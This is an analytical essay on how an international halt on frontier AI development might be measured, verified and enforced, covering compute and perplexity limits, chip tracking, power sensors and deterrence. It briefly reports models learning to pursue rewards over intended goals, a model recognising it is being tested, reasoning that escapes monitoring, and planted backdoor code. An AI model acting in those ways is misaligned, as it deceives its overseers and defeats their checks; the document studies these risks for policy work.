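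The disclosure worried some supporters of a treaty. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. The post mentions Plan A, a proposal that takes almost the opposite approach to the MIRI draft. It would make advances in methods public, on the assumption that monitors would watch every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than Plan A's designers thought, smaller unmonitored clusters become dangerous sooner. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covered only "most" of the Claude models, so the strongest ones could have used more than 10^26.

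Nesov is right about the wording, but developers could soon match even a model that took exactly 10^26 FLOP. The MIRI draft would allow approved runs of up to 10^24 FLOP, or 1% of that amount. If the compute needed fell sixfold each year, a developer starting from Anthropic's methods could match the model with a run at the limit in 2.6 years, or in 1.9 years if the model took only 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Someone without those methods would need longer, which is a reason for a halt to protect them from theft.

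Compute still has some use as a limit. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that compute has become a less reliable guide to capability but still has advantages that many other measures lack. It recommends that governments periodically review their use of compute as a measure and add other kinds of test. A regulator can also estimate the compute for a training run before it starts, whereas most capability tests require someone to build the model first.

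### Limiting perplexity instead

OpenAI has suggested measuring what training produces instead of what goes into it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity. During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text. Its loss is the average of −ln(*q*), where *q* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and better models have lower perplexity. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words.

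Under Pachocki's proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. OpenAI's leaders backed the idea eight days later in *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

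Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute, because it falls when a developer improves its pretraining method, even if the training run is no larger. It also summarises a wide range of abilities in one number. Most tests become useless once models answer nearly every question correctly, but perplexity can keep falling. Developers can measure it before the later stages of training, which may bring new dangers.

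Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI does not say in its proposal where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. Different companies' scores are also hard to compare, because their models divide text into pieces in different ways and are tested on different text. Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it would be enough at first to see how each company's own scores change. That would be useful for tracking progress, but an international limit would need a common test that every state accepted.

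### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed Pachocki's figures and published Anthropic's in return, but raised three objections to using loss as the basis for a limit.

The first is that loss leaves out what a model learns afterwards. In reinforcement learning, the main later stage, developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as writing code. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's comparison of several OpenAI models. The scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests:

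| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 was far more capable. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but was less capable, so a loss limit set between the two would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, though their scores rose from 130 to about 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to indicate only the minimum a model can do.

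Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, tried to measure how much progress a perplexity limit would miss. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best ones, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. A cap on perplexity might therefore cut the pace of progress by about half at most. The leading companies' private models may behave differently, and a cap would give every company a reason to work harder on post-training. On this evidence, a perplexity limit alone would slow progress but not halt it. The MIRI draft's separate limit on post-training addresses this gap, but only while post-training methods do not improve much.

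Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily make their loss look worse than it should. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's examples include changing the last part of pretraining and training a model partly for something other than predicting the next word. These changes need not make the finished product worse, and customers do not pay for low loss. To get a low score on a broad test of ability, however, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie, and an auditor might catch the lie.

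The third objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI less safe by encouraging companies to train smaller models with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of automated training tasks, and if one of them rewards the wrong thing, a model may learn to pursue the reward instead of doing what people want. Kaplan compared four Claude models that had gone through the same later stages of training. On an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the score fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan calls this result preliminary. The largest model was also the best at detecting that it was being tested, which may partly explain its better score.

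OpenAI has the opposite worry. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets people check it. OpenAI found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the checking to improve too. Neither company has shown which danger is greater, and the answer may change as their methods do.

The first two objections are strong against a limit based only on loss but weaker against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements. Kaplan wants to keep loss as an early warning and add a score for the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results.

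These evaluators would need access to unreleased models. Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2, its best released model. A rule that applied only once a model went on sale would not have covered the internal model.

A halt would work best with both compute limits and tests of finished models. A compute limit can stop a training run before it starts, and the tests can show when the limit has become too high. The MIRI draft allows this by letting its technical body test new models in secret and use the results to revise the thresholds.

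### How a halt would end

Scher and colleagues want restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest several conditions for lifting them:

- Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI.
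- A single AI project, under global monitoring, is ready to proceed with caution.

Governments might also want to deal with unemployment or the concentration of power first.

Success on today's models is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which might behave differently once people could no longer correct it. But nobody can collect direct evidence without building one, so requiring it would make the ban permanent. Governments would therefore have to decide how much indirect evidence is enough to lift the halt, and governments with different fears could easily disagree.

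The draft gives both the United States and China a veto. At the error rate used in the earlier example of the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one of them would wrongly refuse to lift the halt is 29%, compared with 82% if ten states had vetoes. A small council reduces the danger that a halt never ends, but it gives other countries little say.

Scher and colleagues would plan for a long halt, which governments could shorten if alignment research went well. They would not rely on AI to do that research quickly enough to keep the halt short, because an AI able to solve the alignment problem might not be safe. Extending a five-year halt would be harder than shortening a long one, since companies and armies would have prepared for the end date.

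Governments could also loosen the limits in steps, which would avoid the sudden jump that might follow from lifting every limit at once. They might raise the training threshold tenfold, study the new models for a year, and raise it again only if the models passed. OpenAI's proposal would similarly loosen limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. But a higher threshold would give a secret project more cover, because the large clusters it needed would be common again.

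A halt might also end before anyone met the conditions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may come to fear a secret project so much that they consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

### Proving safety without giving away secrets

Ending the halt in an orderly way would require developers to show that their systems are safe, and the best evidence of safety often reveals how a system was built. Even during the halt, a company that wanted to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP would have to report its code and data to the technical body, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run on site. Companies might accept this for small models, but after the halt they would be using their most valuable methods, which they may be less willing to reveal.

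They are already reluctant to share such things with far friendlier readers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Pachocki and McCandlish both said that publishing even a few summary figures hurt a developer's competitive position.

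A leading country could lose much of its advantage through a leak. At sixfold annual progress, a method that cuts compute needs by two thirds is worth about seven months. If Amodei is right about the size of the American lead over China, leaking two such methods could erase it. A leak would also threaten the halt itself by helping any secret project.

The METR assessment suggests a compromise in which an outside group sees the evidence and everyone else sees only the group's conclusions. The MIRI draft has similar protections, such as having inspectors read sensitive data in person at a secure site. These arrangements would work if both governments trusted the people who saw the evidence. A government that did not trust them would have to accept a conclusion it could not check, or demand to see the methods itself.

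## Checking that rivals comply

Governments would face that choice from the first day of a halt, because each would want to know whether its rival was following the rules. Verification can miss some violations, but it must make detection likely enough that cheating seems not worth the risk, and early enough that other governments can still act.

Nuclear inspections offer a benchmark for both the chance and the timing of detection. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) puts the International Atomic Energy Agency's target at about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. For timing, inspectors use break-out time, roughly how long a state would need to make a nuclear weapon. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that break-out time affects how often inspectors have to check.

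### Detection in time

Suppose inspectors have a hypothetical 30% chance each year of finding a secret AI project. The project then has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of going undetected for two years, so the chance that inspectors find it in that time is 51%. That chance rises to 66% after three years and reaches 90% after about six and a half.

Whether that is good enough depends on how long the project needs. In the earlier example, a rival with 1% of the leader's compute needed between 1.3 and 4.4 years to match a frozen frontier, depending on how fast methods improved. Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to do AI research might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. Suppose also that governments need six months to confirm a discovery and stop the project:

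| Time the project needs | Chance of finding it before it finishes | Chance of finding it at least six months before |
|---|---|---|
| 4.4 years | 79% | 75% |
| 2.6 years | 60% | 53% |
| 1.3 years | 37% | 25% |
| 6 months | 16% | 0% |

A 30% yearly chance of detection is a fair safeguard against a slow project but a poor one against a fast project. To have a 90% chance of finding the 2.6-year project at least six months before it finishes, inspectors would need a yearly chance of about 67%, and for the 1.3-year project they would need about 94%. Superintelligence may take longer to build than a model that matches today's best, which would give inspectors more time.

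The arithmetic also assumes a fresh 30% chance of detection every year. Suppose instead that half of all secret projects are impossible for inspectors to find, and that each year they find 60% of the others still hidden. The chance of detecting a project in the first year is still 30%, but the cumulative chance is only 42% after two years and 47% after three, and it can never pass 50%. A different method of detection would then help more than another year of the same one.

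*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a scheme based on this idea, with six largely independent layers: features built into AI chips, taps on the connections between chips, sensors that measure things such as power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. If each layer had a 30% chance of catching a particular violation in a year, and the layers were fully independent, the six together would have an 88% chance of catching it.

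A rival that cheats will choose the violation that inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations in known data centres and 30% in hidden ones, Baker and colleagues would rate the whole system's strength at close to 30%.

A weak search that finds nothing is also little evidence that a rival is complying. A government that thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating should still think there is a 15% chance after a year's search finds nothing, if the search had a 30% chance of detecting cheating. If the search had a 90% chance of detecting it, the figure would fall to about 2%. Some search of this kind is necessary because states do sometimes break treaties in secret, as the Soviet Union did with the ban on biological weapons.

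### Chip production and sales

New chips are the easiest thing to check because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, that the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines needed to print them, and that only three firms make the fast memory the chips use. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and follow them through testing, packaging and installation. This would prove that new chips had reached a monitored building, but not how they were used there. Tracking chips this way needs no new technology, and the parties could shut any factory that inspectors could not track.

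Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If 1% of the declared chips were missing from their declared locations, a random check of 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The method is much weaker against small diversions. There are about 20 million advanced AI chips in the world, so 2,000 missing chips would be 0.01% of the total, and a check of 300 would have only a 3% chance of detecting the diversion. Inspectors would have to check about 30,000 chips for a 95% chance.

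Older chips are harder to find because companies sold them before anyone was keeping track. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them. It attributes 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Even known owners may not have said where their chips are. If inspectors tracked all new production, no more chips could go missing, so the search would at least not get harder over time.

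The known total helps with a basic problem of verification, which is that a state can prove it has something much more easily than it can prove it has no secret project. Harack and colleagues observe that when the supply of an essential input such as chips is limited, every chip a state accounts for reduces the largest secret project it could be running.

Governments also need to know who rents chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's compute by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed used and the time they ran. For example, 1,000 H100s with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of it for 30 days, perform about 10^24 FLOP, the threshold at which the MIRI draft would ban training. The companies already have the billing records for this, but they would have to pool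 them, since one customer may use several providers. They would report to the American export-control agency twice a year, which is too slow for a halt because a month-long run could have ended five months before it was reported.

### Data centres

Inspectors can visit a declared data centre to verify that the declared chips are there. They can count the chips, compare the building with its plans and install cameras that show if someone has tampered with them. Nuclear inspectors already do similar things.

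Finding an undeclared site is much harder, and the difficulty depends on its size. Large data centres need large cooling plants, which satellites can photograph without anyone's permission. In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre that drew more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but missed all four of the smaller ones. At the rate used earlier for an H100, sites of different sizes would reach 10^24 FLOP in these times:

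| H100s at the site | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | How easily outsiders could find it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | Hard to conceal, though not impossible |
| 10,000 | 3 days | Mostly detectable if nobody is hiding it |
| 1,000 | 1 month | Much harder to detect |
| 100 | 10 months | Looks like an ordinary building |

Satellites are therefore good at finding sites that could compete with today's largest developers, but they would often miss smaller sites that could still break the draft's training limit. No outside observer could reliably detect a cluster just above the draft's limit of 16 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten stress that their 10,000-chip figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

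Electricity use gives inspectors another clue. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) examines how accounting for the electricity on a national grid could limit the number of undeclared chips, though it leaves out power generated off the grid. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from other large computations, such as climate simulations, so a heavy load is only a reason to visit a building.

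People working on an AI project may report violations that satellites miss. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's Gemini. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance of at least one report would be 94%. For a team of 35 it would be about 30%, the figure in the example above. A state could lower these odds by choosing loyal people and watching them closely, and AI may soon let smaller teams do the same work. But whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so governments could start them at once.

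### What known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out whether anyone is using them for forbidden training. There are several ways to do this:

| Tool | What it observes | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records signed by the chip | The code and data it ran | How someone produced a given model | Early versions exist, but their security is too weak |
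| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power sensors | The current that chips draw | Whether they are training, or working harder than declared | Works in tests, but nobody has installed it at scale |
| Repeating part of a run | Whether the same result comes out | That the declared run took place | Needs secure computers and better tests for false declarations |

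The records would reveal the most, but inspectors would have to rely on the monitored chips to produce them accurately. Baker and colleagues found that researchers had repeatedly broken the security features of leading manufacturers' chips. Replacing 4 million H100s with more secure chips at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion. External devices avoid much of this problem because governments can add them to existing chips and design them solely for security.

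Sensors have improved quickly. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current a chip drew over 23.4 hours while it was idle, training or running a finished model. A program that had learned the pattern of permitted work flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including those Kimpson had tried to disguise. When training alternated with permitted work, the program detected all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds.

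The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but if 10,000 sensors did the same, they would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would probably have to look for many alarms at once, which a large training run should cause. A more serious weakness is that the program depends on an honest recording of permitted work. If the recording is corrupt, the program can miss training without giving any sign of a problem.

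Measuring a whole building's power use would be less intrusive than attaching a sensor to every chip, but also less precise. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a probe on a chip's power cables can tell training from other work with 97% accuracy. Training also makes a building's power use rise and fall about once a second, as the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results, but this pattern is harder to detect at the building's meter than at the chip.

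Even a perfect sensor would show only that chips were training. The MIRI draft allows some training, so inspectors would also have to know how large the run was and what methods it used. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The fingerprint is a short code computed from the data. It does not reveal the data, but it would no longer match them if someone altered them later. The operator would then have to show, on request, that its declared work accounted for the recorded traffic. This method would not cover chips in undeclared buildings.

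In July 2025 Harack and colleagues judged that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They assumed that developers could spread training over many small sites and that methods would improve fast, so the estimate is not obviously optimistic. They thought engineers might develop and install external devices with as little as several months of focused work, while new features inside chips would take years to spread.

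AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that governments need not wait for any of this. American and Chinese inspectors could work inside the other country's AI companies, question the staff, and read their messages, code and records of computer use. The companies already keep most of these records. The argument is persuasive for publicly known companies, and human inspectors could check detailed rules that no sensor can. To detect secret projects, the proposal relies on counting chips, but perhaps a million chips are still unaccounted for.

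### Research

Research is the hardest thing to check because ideas aren't physical and people can often test them on a few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s to work out about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s is half the number the MIRI draft would let anyone keep unmonitored. But some ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so a secret team trying to reach the frontier would eventually need more chips, which would make it easier to find.

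Scher, one of the four authors of the MIRI draft, lists 28 ways to check or support limits on research. They fall into four groups, each in order of priority:

| Target | Number of measures | First in the group | Last in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblower programmes | Sting operations |
| Declared organisations that could easily break the rules | 12 | AI review of their code | Controlled workplaces |
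| Use of declared chips | 5 | Reviewing training runs for new methods | Letting chips run only approved models |
| Spread of dangerous tools and knowledge | 3 | Preventing AI that can do AI research | Keeping today's methods and data secret |

The order of the list reflects an informal judgement of costs and benefits. Scher gives no scores or odds of detection, so readers cannot tell from the list whether the checks would have a 30% or a 90% chance of detecting a violation in a given year. Five of the 28 items, such as educating researchers about the rules, are not checks in the usual sense.

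Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence agencies the best means of finding secret projects. A programme could reward informants, as the American financial regulator does by paying them 10–30% of the penalties it collects. The regulator has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. Countries could also offer asylum to informants and their families.

Scher prefers automated checks for declared organisations. An AI could read all of a company's code and report only whether it found forbidden research, so inspectors would not see the code. Inspectors would need to know that the AI was competent, that nobody could trick it and that it had been given all the code, none of which is easy to show.

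Reviewing large training runs can expose research that inspectors missed when it happened. If a team secretly discovered a better method and used it on monitored chips, inspectors would see something that no permitted project had produced. The secret research would therefore be much less valuable unless the team also had a large secret data centre.

Scher concludes that secret data centres are the greatest difficulty for this reason, and because AI could also do the research there. Today a secret project needs both chips and rare experts, so inspectors can look for either. If AI can replace the experts, inspectors will have only the chips to look for. Scher is unsure how easily countries could verify limits on research, and warns that governments could misuse some of the measures for political repression.

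The checks might work even if they missed a lot. Scher guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its former level. If progress in methods slowed in proportion, a sixfold yearly improvement would become 1.2-fold at most. At that rate, a rival with 1% of the leader's compute would need more than 20 years to catch up. Scher acknowledges that the guess is speculative, and penalties would achieve much less if AI did most of the research.

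### Reassurance and exposure

An inspection thorough enough to settle these doubts could also show a rival how the best systems work. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is so rare because the information a rival needs to judge whether a state is complying may also help the rival harm that state. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* applies their argument to AI. It adds that some nuclear treaties worked partly because both sides accepted that they were equally vulnerable, but states may not accept this in a race that could give the winner a lasting monopoly.

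Harack and colleagues explain that the problem is worst when the information is very sensitive and when inspectors see more than they need. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors because he feared that foreign powers would use what they learned about his security forces to attack his regime. Inspectors checking AI would like a list of every chip's location, but an army that depended on those chips would not want its rival to have that list.

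Suppose that two governments are considering three kinds of inspection, with these invented results:

| Inspection | Chance of detecting a violation within a year | Lead the more advanced side loses through leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | 20% | 1 month |
| Sensors and site visits | 50% | 3 months |
| Full access to companies | 90% | 9 months |

If the side that is behind requires at least a 70% chance of detection, and the leader will give up no more than four months of its lead, they cannot agree on any of the three options. Better sensors that raised the middle option's chance of detection to 75% without leaking more would make a deal possible. Research on verification can therefore change what governments can agree on, even if their aims stay the same.

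Most proposals for such tools try to give inspectors an answer without showing them the evidence behind it. Harack and colleagues describe a neutral data centre that both sides would build and guard together. It would take in a developer's code and data and release only a result, such as "complies" or "does not comply". They also think special enclosures could let inspectors monitor chips without learning exactly where the chips are. Nobody has yet built a neutral data centre that both governments would trust with their most valuable secrets.

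AI Frontiers replies that rivals can already steal most of these secrets, so inspectors would expose little more. That would be true if spies already knew everything an inspection would reveal, but they get only part of the information and cannot ask an engineer to explain it. Inspectors with permanent access would probably learn more, and the leading country would lose more from this than the country behind it.

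The trade-off becomes easier as both governments grow more afraid of superintelligence. In the earlier stag hunt, a more frightened government needs less confidence that its rival will hold back, so it can accept weaker checks. It also has less reason to protect its lead, because it no longer wants to race.

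## Penalties for violators and for states that stay out

Catching a violation achieves little unless somebody acts on it. Police and courts do that within a country, but no equivalent body can enforce rules against a great power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes states as having no central authority above them. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions or military action, but the United States and China each have a veto and could block any measure against themselves.

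A halt can still be enforceable in a weaker sense. Other states may be able to impose penalties that outweigh the gains from a violation, or members may comply because they would be worse off without the agreement.

### When cheating does not pay

Suppose that a government that cheats gains *G* if nobody catches it and loses *S* if somebody does, compared with keeping the agreement. If the chance that others catch it in time is *d*, it can expect (1 − *d*)*G* − *dS* from cheating. This is below zero, so cheating does not pay, when:

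*d* > *G* / (*G* + *S*)

If *G* is 10 and *S* is 40, a 20% chance of detection is enough. The requirement rises quickly as the prize grows:

| Gain from undetected cheating | Chance of detection needed if the loss is 40 | Loss needed if the chance of detection is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 30 |
| 40 | 50% | 120 |
| 360 | 90% | 1,080 |
| 3,960 | 99% | 11,880 |

A government that expects superintelligence to give it permanent dominance may see the prize as almost unlimited, but the penalty cannot exceed what the state has to lose. Deterring it would then require a chance of detection close to 100%, which no proposed inspection system comes near. The 25% in the last column is the chance, in an earlier example, that inspectors would find a 1.3-year secret project in time to stop it.

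Other governments must also be willing to act. If they have a 60% chance of detecting a violation but only a 50% chance of responding to it, *d* is 30%.

Evidence that advanced AI is dangerous can reduce the need for punishment, because a state that fears the technology more expects to gain less from building it alone. In the LessWrong model, building alone was worth 5 to a state that put the risk of doom at 5%, and −10 to one that put it at 20%. With a penalty of 40, deterring the less worried state requires an 11% chance of detection, while the more worried state needs no penalty.

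*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies similar reasoning to a nuclear first strike. Let π be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not, and *I* the loss from attempting the strike, whatever the outcome. Striking makes sense only if the prize is larger than (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. If *D* is 1,000 and *I* is 10, the prize has to exceed 1,020 when π is 50%, and 19,200 when π is 5%. Weapons that can survive an attack keep π low, so only a very large prize would justify striking first. The paper argues that nothing similar protects the loser of a race to superintelligence, because a winner in control of its system would be too powerful for anyone to retaliate against. If so, a penalty has to take effect before the project finishes.

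Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes that states publicly agree to punish any defector by more than it gained. A loss just above the gain would deter cheating if the chance of detection was at least 50%. Manheim adds that the agreement would show a future superintelligence how to remedy the defection that created it. This seems a strong assumption, because the system would have to act against its own makers for breaking a treaty.

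### From protest to air strikes

Governments would normally begin with questions and complaints. These can clear up a misunderstanding or alert a government that a company is breaking the rules, but they impose almost no penalty on a determined violator.

Economic sanctions cost more, but their record is mixed. Scher and colleagues note that the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iran several times over its nuclear programme and lifted most of them after Iran agreed to limits in 2015. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a weapon in 2006 and kept building more despite sanctions. Sanctions can persuade a government to negotiate if it wants trade more than the forbidden project, but a fast AI project might be finished before they take effect.

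Denying a state advanced chips directly hinders its AI project. American export controls are the main test of this so far, and Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from an estimated 12–14 months to two or three while the controls grew tighter. This does not show that the controls were useless, since Amodei's estimate of the gap is larger, and the gap might have closed even faster without them. A coalition that included China could also deny chips far more thoroughly, because a holdout could not turn to Chinese manufacturers instead. But the holdout would keep the chips it already had, and better methods might let it catch up within a few years without buying more.

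Sabotage can slow a project without open war. The best-known example is Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly built jointly by the United States and Israel, which destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers can also recover from a spoiled training run by returning to an earlier saved copy of the model. A subtler attack would plant hidden malicious code in the model. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that a rival might stop a government from trusting its own AI with military work just by claiming to have done this.

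Military strikes do more damage, and states have used them against weapons programmes. The United States bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed inspectors, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran has since attacked Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. According to Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026), some banks in the Emirates reported outages, and Amazon advised customers to move their operations to data centres elsewhere. Attacking data centres to stop AI work can thus harm people who have nothing to do with AI, while the work moves to another data centre.

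Even a strike that destroyed 90% of a country's AI chips might not gain much time. At the rates of progress used earlier, better methods would make up for the loss in 1.3 to 2.2 years. If the country also doubled its remaining compute every year, the shorter of these times would fall to about 11 months. Research would probably slow with so few chips, so the real delay could be longer, but the attackers might have to strike repeatedly to stop the project for good.

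### Disputes, protective action and withdrawal

The MIRI draft treaty turns these measures into a procedure. Under Article XI, a state that suspects another of cheating notifies it, and the accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain, compared with ten days under the treaty banning chemical weapons. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can investigate. If it finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "protective actions".

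Under this procedure, the United States or China could block a finding against itself because, as MIRI explains, the council acts by consensus.

Article XII lets a member get around the veto by taking protective action without waiting for the council, if it has credible evidence that anyone is developing superintelligence or is about to. This can mean cyberattacks, seizing chips or bombing data centres. Except in an emergency, the member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must limit harm to civilians and publish its reasons, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. The other members promise not to retaliate against an action that meets these requirements, and the council reviews each one afterwards.

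Scher and colleagues think that stating all this openly makes the threat more believable and harder to abuse. But the attacking state also decides whether its own evidence is credible, and if it sits on the council, it could presumably block a finding that it was wrong. For the two leading powers, Article XII mostly describes when each may use force against the other.

Article XV lets a member withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests in danger. It must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After it leaves, other states may still take protective action if it tries to build superintelligence. A government leaving in order to race would hardly surrender the chips it needed, so the clause would work mainly as a warning. Scher and colleagues mention a firmer option, in which American and Chinese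 officials install switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. That would make withdrawal much less attractive, but would also let each government cripple the other's AI industry even if the other had not violated the agreement.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence even if they have no treaty. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. Under MAIM, nobody waits to be attacked. A government holds back because it expects its rivals to wreck the project before it is finished. The argument needs three premises:

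1. Rivals can see when a project is becoming dangerous.
2. They can disable it.
3. The government behind the project believes that they will.

Hendrycks proposes treating a large fleet of AIs doing AI research with no human involvement as the danger sign. MIRI objects that developers approach this point gradually, so no single step clearly justifies an attack, and that by the time the fleet is running it may be too late. MIRI also finds the argument circular, because Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

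Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections give rivals months or years between fully automated research and superintelligence. They add that AI companies are easy to spy on, and that a threat can work without an exact trigger. American generals have said they might answer a severe enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tried to find out how severe it would have to be. This is a reasonable answer about vague threats but a less convincing one about gradual progress, because taking down a power grid is sudden and everyone notices it, while AI companies are automating their research gradually.

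Analysts also disagree about whether rivals could disable a project. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that frontier data centres are huge, hot and hard to hide underground, and that the chip supply chain depends on a few fragile links. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, answers that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that sabotage would not stop the progress in algorithms and hardware that makes each later attempt easier. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only to delay superintelligence for some years, until states can set up a system with proper verification.

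The most serious objection to the third premise, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote, comes from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). The paper argues that a state loses its project whether it halts the project itself or suffers sabotage, so it may as well try. If so, *S* in the deterrence condition is only the wasted money and effort. If success is worth 10 and the wasted money and effort are worth 1, rivals need a 91% chance of stopping the project to deter the state.

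Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that its rivals would escalate each time it refused to back down. This raises *S*, but by threatening things other than the AI project, and MIRI warns that threats of punishment tend to be less stable than threats to make an attempt fail.

Delaney estimates the probabilities in a similar chain of events, with China as the state that would attack. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. If China does expect this, Delaney gives a 60% chance that it will delay the American effort by at least six months, and if it does, a 60% chance that the United States will back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25%. These are one analyst's judgements, but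 raising each to 80% would still give only 51%.

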